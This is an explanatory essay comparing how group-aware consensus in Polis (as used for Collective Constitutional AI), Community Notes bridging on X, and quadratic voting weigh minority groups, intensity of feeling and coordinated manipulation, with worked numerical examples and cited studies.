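Polis, the voting website behind Collective Constitutional AI, sorts participants into opinion groups and scores each statement across all of them. For each group, the software estimates the probability that a random member agrees with the statement:

P = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted).

Adding 1 to a group's agree votes and 2 to its total votes sets the estimate of its agreement to one half before anyone has voted, and has little effect once the group has cast a hundred votes. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. The group-aware consensus score is the product of all the groups' estimates.

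Suppose one group has 900 members, of whom 95% agree with a statement, and another has 100 members, of whom 20% agree. Overall support is 87.5%, but the score is about 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, far below the 0.723 cut-off used in Collective Constitutional AI. A statement with 86% support in both groups has slightly less support overall, but it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and passes.

The formula ignores group size, which gives the smaller group something close to a veto. Even if all 900 members of the large group agree, 28 of the other 100 (2.8% of all participants) can keep the statement below the cut-off by disagreeing or passing. This is deliberate. According to *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, a single small group united in opposition can prevent a high score, which guards against a "tyranny of the majority".

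The small group can block statements but cannot get its own approved. If all 100 of its members want a rule and only 20% of the 900 do, the rule scores 0.20 and fails, so the developer's existing practice continues. The veto therefore helps people who want to stop something more than people who need a change, such as blind users who want a chatbot to describe images in more detail.

A small group's estimate can also be based on very few votes. In Collective Constitutional AI, each statement that survived moderation received about 139 votes on average. A group with a tenth of the participants would have cast about 14 of those votes, so one person changing their vote would have moved the group's estimate by about six percentage points. Huang and colleagues report a median score of 0.70, just under the cut-off, so shifts of that size could have decided whether some statements were included in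 the list.

### How Polis finds the groups

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Polis software infers groups from people's votes, without a predefined list of groups. The software records each agreement as 1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0. If a person never saw a statement, it fills in the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements. It then uses principal components analysis to place people on a two-dimensional map, where those who voted alike are close together. Finally, it tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five clusters and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly.

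That number matters because every additional group adds another factor below 1 to the product.

| Opinion groups | Score of a statement with 86% support in every group | Support needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 94% |

Adding a group can also change which statements rank highest, even if nobody changes a vote. For example, a statement that 95% of one group and 80% of another support scores 0.76 and beats the statement with 86% support in every group. If the software then splits the second group into equal halves, with 100% and 60% support, the first statement's score drops to 0.57, below the other's 0.64.

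Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations. Polis had reported two groups in about three-quarters of those where the number of groups was known. When Gelauff recalculated the number from the final votes in 112 conversations, it changed in 42, usually upwards. This happens because Polis updates its groups while people are still voting and starts each calculation from the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff does not consider his numbers more correct, and the Computational Democracy Project likewise holds that there is no "right way" to detect opinion groups. A veto can therefore belong to a group that another reasonable analysis would not have found.

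Many minority groups never get a veto, because they do not vote as a bloc on most statements. For example, 1,000 participants might be split into two equal opinion groups, each with five members who have speech impairments. They vote on the statement that a voice assistant should reply as soon as a speaker pauses. All ten people with speech impairments disagree, and 90% of everyone else agrees. Support is then about 89% in each group, and the statement scores 0.79. It passes easily, even though the assistant would cut those ten people off.

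Polis also chooses which statement each participant sees next, and it favours popular ones. Gelauff calculates that if two otherwise similar statements have ten votes each, one that all ten voters accepted is 121 times as likely to be shown as one that all ten rejected. If the first ten voters all belong to the majority, an idea that matters to a small group may never reach the people who would support it. A bug switched off the preference for popular statements between March 2025 and July 2026.

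Campaigns can also exploit Polis, because it normally recognises participants only by a browser cookie, and someone who deletes the cookie can return as a new person. Fake participants who all vote the same way might even form a cluster with its own near-veto.

### Bridging in Community Notes

Bridging promotes items rated well by people who usually disagree. The largest example is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. At first, a majority of ratings decided whether a note was helpful. In March 2022 the platform, then called Twitter, switched to bridging (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

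A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software then looks for the numbers that best fit all the ratings in this equation:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is a general baseline and iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints, which the software infers from who agrees with whom. If both factors have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X's core model publishes a note only if iₙ is at least 0.40 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions.

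The earlier figures show the effect. Leave out μ and iᵤ, and place 900 raters at +1 and 100 at −1. If 95% of the large camp and 20% of the small one find a note helpful, the equation fits exactly when iₙ = 0.575 and fₙ = 0.375, because 0.575 + 0.375 = 0.95 and 0.575 − 0.375 = 0.20. A note that 86% of each camp likes has iₙ = 0.86 and fₙ = 0. It would narrowly lose a plain count, but it has much the higher score here. (X's threshold of 0.40 applies after subtracting μ and iᵤ, so it does not carry over to this simplified case.)

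The real software also pulls each iₙ towards zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. Laprevotte calculates that a note with k ratings needs an average rating of at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k), after adjusting for its raters' habits and viewpoints, or 0.76 with 10 ratings and 0.44 with 100. This makes it hard for a few friends to publish a note by themselves, but a good note on an obscure post may take a long time to appear.

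### Accuracy, speed and the notes nobody sees

The notes seem accurate, at least on health. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. It also cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

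Speed is the main weakness. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and cites research suggesting that roughly 80% of a post's engagement has happened by then. Meta, which has adopted a similar system, had published 6% of more than 15,000 notes by September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. A published note can also disappear again as new ratings arrive, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026).

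Many unpublished notes are probably bad, and a low share of published notes is not a fault if it comes from rejecting bad ones. But Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that failed only the helpfulness threshold and found that about a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Most older notes in that position got no further ratings from established raters after three days.

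Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X published. Randomly sampled raters found the added notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for X's own selection.

The proposal makes it harder to block good notes, but it can also make it easier to push bad ones through. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted under X's current rules, but only 6% under the proposal. Five accounts working together could get 18% of their targets published, up from 4%. Earlier simulations that Laprevotte cites found that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress chosen notes, and that accounts could cheat by pretending to belong to opposite camps.

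### Groups that one line of viewpoints misses

Bridging protects people on the smaller side of the divide that the software has found. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely split people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that did not split people on the second divide either, but only 11.7% of those that split people most on that divide.

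This does not prove that X is hiding good notes. The low-scoring notes also had lower general helpfulness when the researchers used both divides, so a two-line model with the same threshold would not publish them either. However, the single-line model does not record that one side of the second divide finds them helpful.

The consequences could be worse where the main conflict is not between left and right. The Oversight Board's March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, warns that in countries divided by ethnicity, religion, language and caste at once, a misleading note about a minority could pass because the majority groups agree on it. The board advised Meta to use extreme caution in such countries.

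Small language communities have a simpler problem, a shortage of raters. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X publishes 7.8% of Greek-script notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Greek notes typically receive 19 ratings instead of 37, and adjusting for this raises the Greek rate to 11.7%. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more Greek speakers rather than lowering the threshold for publication, since a coordinated group is easiest to assemble in a small community.

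The system also has vocal minorities. The most active 1% of raters supply 23% of all ratings, a weight ratio of 23, and the most active 10% supply 61.5%. The model can offset a heavy rater's generosity or politics, but it cannot detect a blind spot that the most active raters share if it is unrelated to politics.

### Quadratic voting

Neither group-aware consensus nor bridging records how much people care. Quadratic voting, an idea associated with the economist Glen Weyl, does this by letting people buy extra votes at a rising price. Everyone receives the same number of credits, and v votes on one issue cost v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

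If everyone has 100 credits, ten people who spend them all on one issue cast 100 votes in total, the same as 100 people who cast one vote each. The ten have nothing left for other issues, while each of the 100 still has 99 credits.

Because the total cost in credits is the square of the number of votes cast on an issue, each additional vote costs more than the last. The third costs 5 credits and the tenth costs 19. A sensible voter stops when the next vote costs more than it is worth to them, so someone who cares twice as much about an issue buys roughly twice as many votes. If every vote cost one credit, people would tend to put all their credits on their favourite issue, and the count would show little more than which issue each person favoured.

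Exaggerating also leaves a voter with less influence on other issues. Casting ten votes instead of four takes 84 more credits, enough for nine votes on something else. This discourages exaggeration only if the ballot includes other issues the voter cares about. If an AI company asks a single question, leftover credits are useless, so everyone casts ten votes and the result is the same as in an ordinary majority vote.

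There is little evidence from AI so far. One team in OpenAI's grant programme let people spread voting tokens over many statements. The team found that participants considered a method fairer and more democratic when it showed how strongly people felt and gave everyone an equal say. This supports recording strength of feeling, but it is evidence about whether participants accept the method and does not show that the resulting rules were better.

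### False identities and traded votes

Quadratic voting limits the influence of one person with strong views, but that person can get around the limit by using false identities. Someone who spends 100 credits on an issue gets ten votes. If she splits the credits among 100 false identities, each buys one vote, and she gets 100 votes. If the organiser gives each new account its own 100 credits, she gets 1,000 votes.

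If every account in a quadratic vote receives free credits, a person with 100 accounts can cast 100 times as many votes, as she could in any vote without identity checks. Splitting a fixed budget across those accounts gives her ten times as many votes, because casting n votes on an issue from one account requires n² credits. This second gain matters most where people can buy credits or move them between accounts. Identity checks would prevent both, though they may exclude people without documents and deter those who need to stay anonymous.

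Real people can gain by coordinating too. Suppose Ana cares only about privacy and Ben only about accessibility. Acting alone, each buys ten votes on their own issue. If they agree to support each other, each can buy seven votes on both issues for 98 credits, and each cause receives 14 votes instead of ten. Identity checks cannot stop this, and a secret ballot helps only by making it hard for Ana to verify that Ben kept his promise. Members of an organised campaign trust one another, so they are well placed to make such deals.

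### Why no counting rule is neutral

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a decision. Researchers in the field define conditions that a fair rule might meet, called axioms, and work out which rules meet them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this method throughout AI development, from deciding whether to build a system to choosing its data and training objectives.

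One possible condition is that a proposal should pass if most people support it. A plain count meets this condition by definition, but group-aware consensus does not, as the proposal with 87.5% support shows, and neither does quadratic voting. If the 875 supporters of that proposal cast one vote each and the 125 opponents each spend 64 credits on eight votes, the proposal loses by 1,000 votes to 875.

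Another condition, justified representation, applies when people choose a short list of statements. If n people choose k statements, then in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement, at least one person should approve of something on the list. With 100 people and five places, the condition protects groups of 20 or more. Suppose 60 people approve of the same five statements and the other 40 approve only of a sixth. Choosing the five statements with the most approvals fills the list with the majority's choices and breaks the condition. Replacing one of those five with the sixth would meet it.

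Justified representation can still be too easy to satisfy. A single statement that nearly everyone approves of may count as representing them all, even if it leaves out what a particular group needs. A stricter version assigns each person to one statement on the list, with about the same number of people per statement, so one popular platitude cannot represent everyone.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several selection rules on Americans' opinions about protests. No rule did best by every democratic standard. On divisive questions, choosing the statements with the most approvals left at least as many people unrepresented as choosing at random. Bridging left fewer people unrepresented, and rules based on justified representation usually left the fewest when the list had only two or three places. Bridging was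 the best at finding statements acceptable to every political group. Only two of the six questions were divisive, and software had predicted many of the votes, but the results were similar in data from a British online assembly.

The table compares the three counting rules.

| Rule | What raises a proposal's chances | Protection for small groups | Exposure to coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware consensus | Agreement in every opinion group | Near-veto for a group that forms its own cluster, none for one spread across clusters | A bloc that votes alike can block statements, but struggles to pass its own |
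| Bridging | Good ratings from people who usually disagree | Strong for the smaller side of the main divide, weak for groups defined by another divide or with few raters | A few accounts can suppress items; promoting them takes accounts that pose as opponents |
| Quadratic voting | Many supporters, or fewer who give up votes elsewhere | Strong for people who care intensely about one issue and know about the vote | False identities and traded votes both pay |

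Somebody has to decide how much weight to give to the number of people who hold a view, how strongly they hold it, and how much different groups agree, because mathematics cannot settle that. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to make such choices democratically, including how much weight each stakeholder group should have. One option they give is a deliberative council advised by experts. That council would need its own voting rule, which somebody would have to choose without a vote.

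An organiser can at least announce the rule before voting opens and publish the anonymised votes afterwards, so that anyone can recount them under a different rule. In the example, the public would then learn that 87.5% of participants supported the proposal and that 80% of one group did not, which is more useful than hearing only that it failed.
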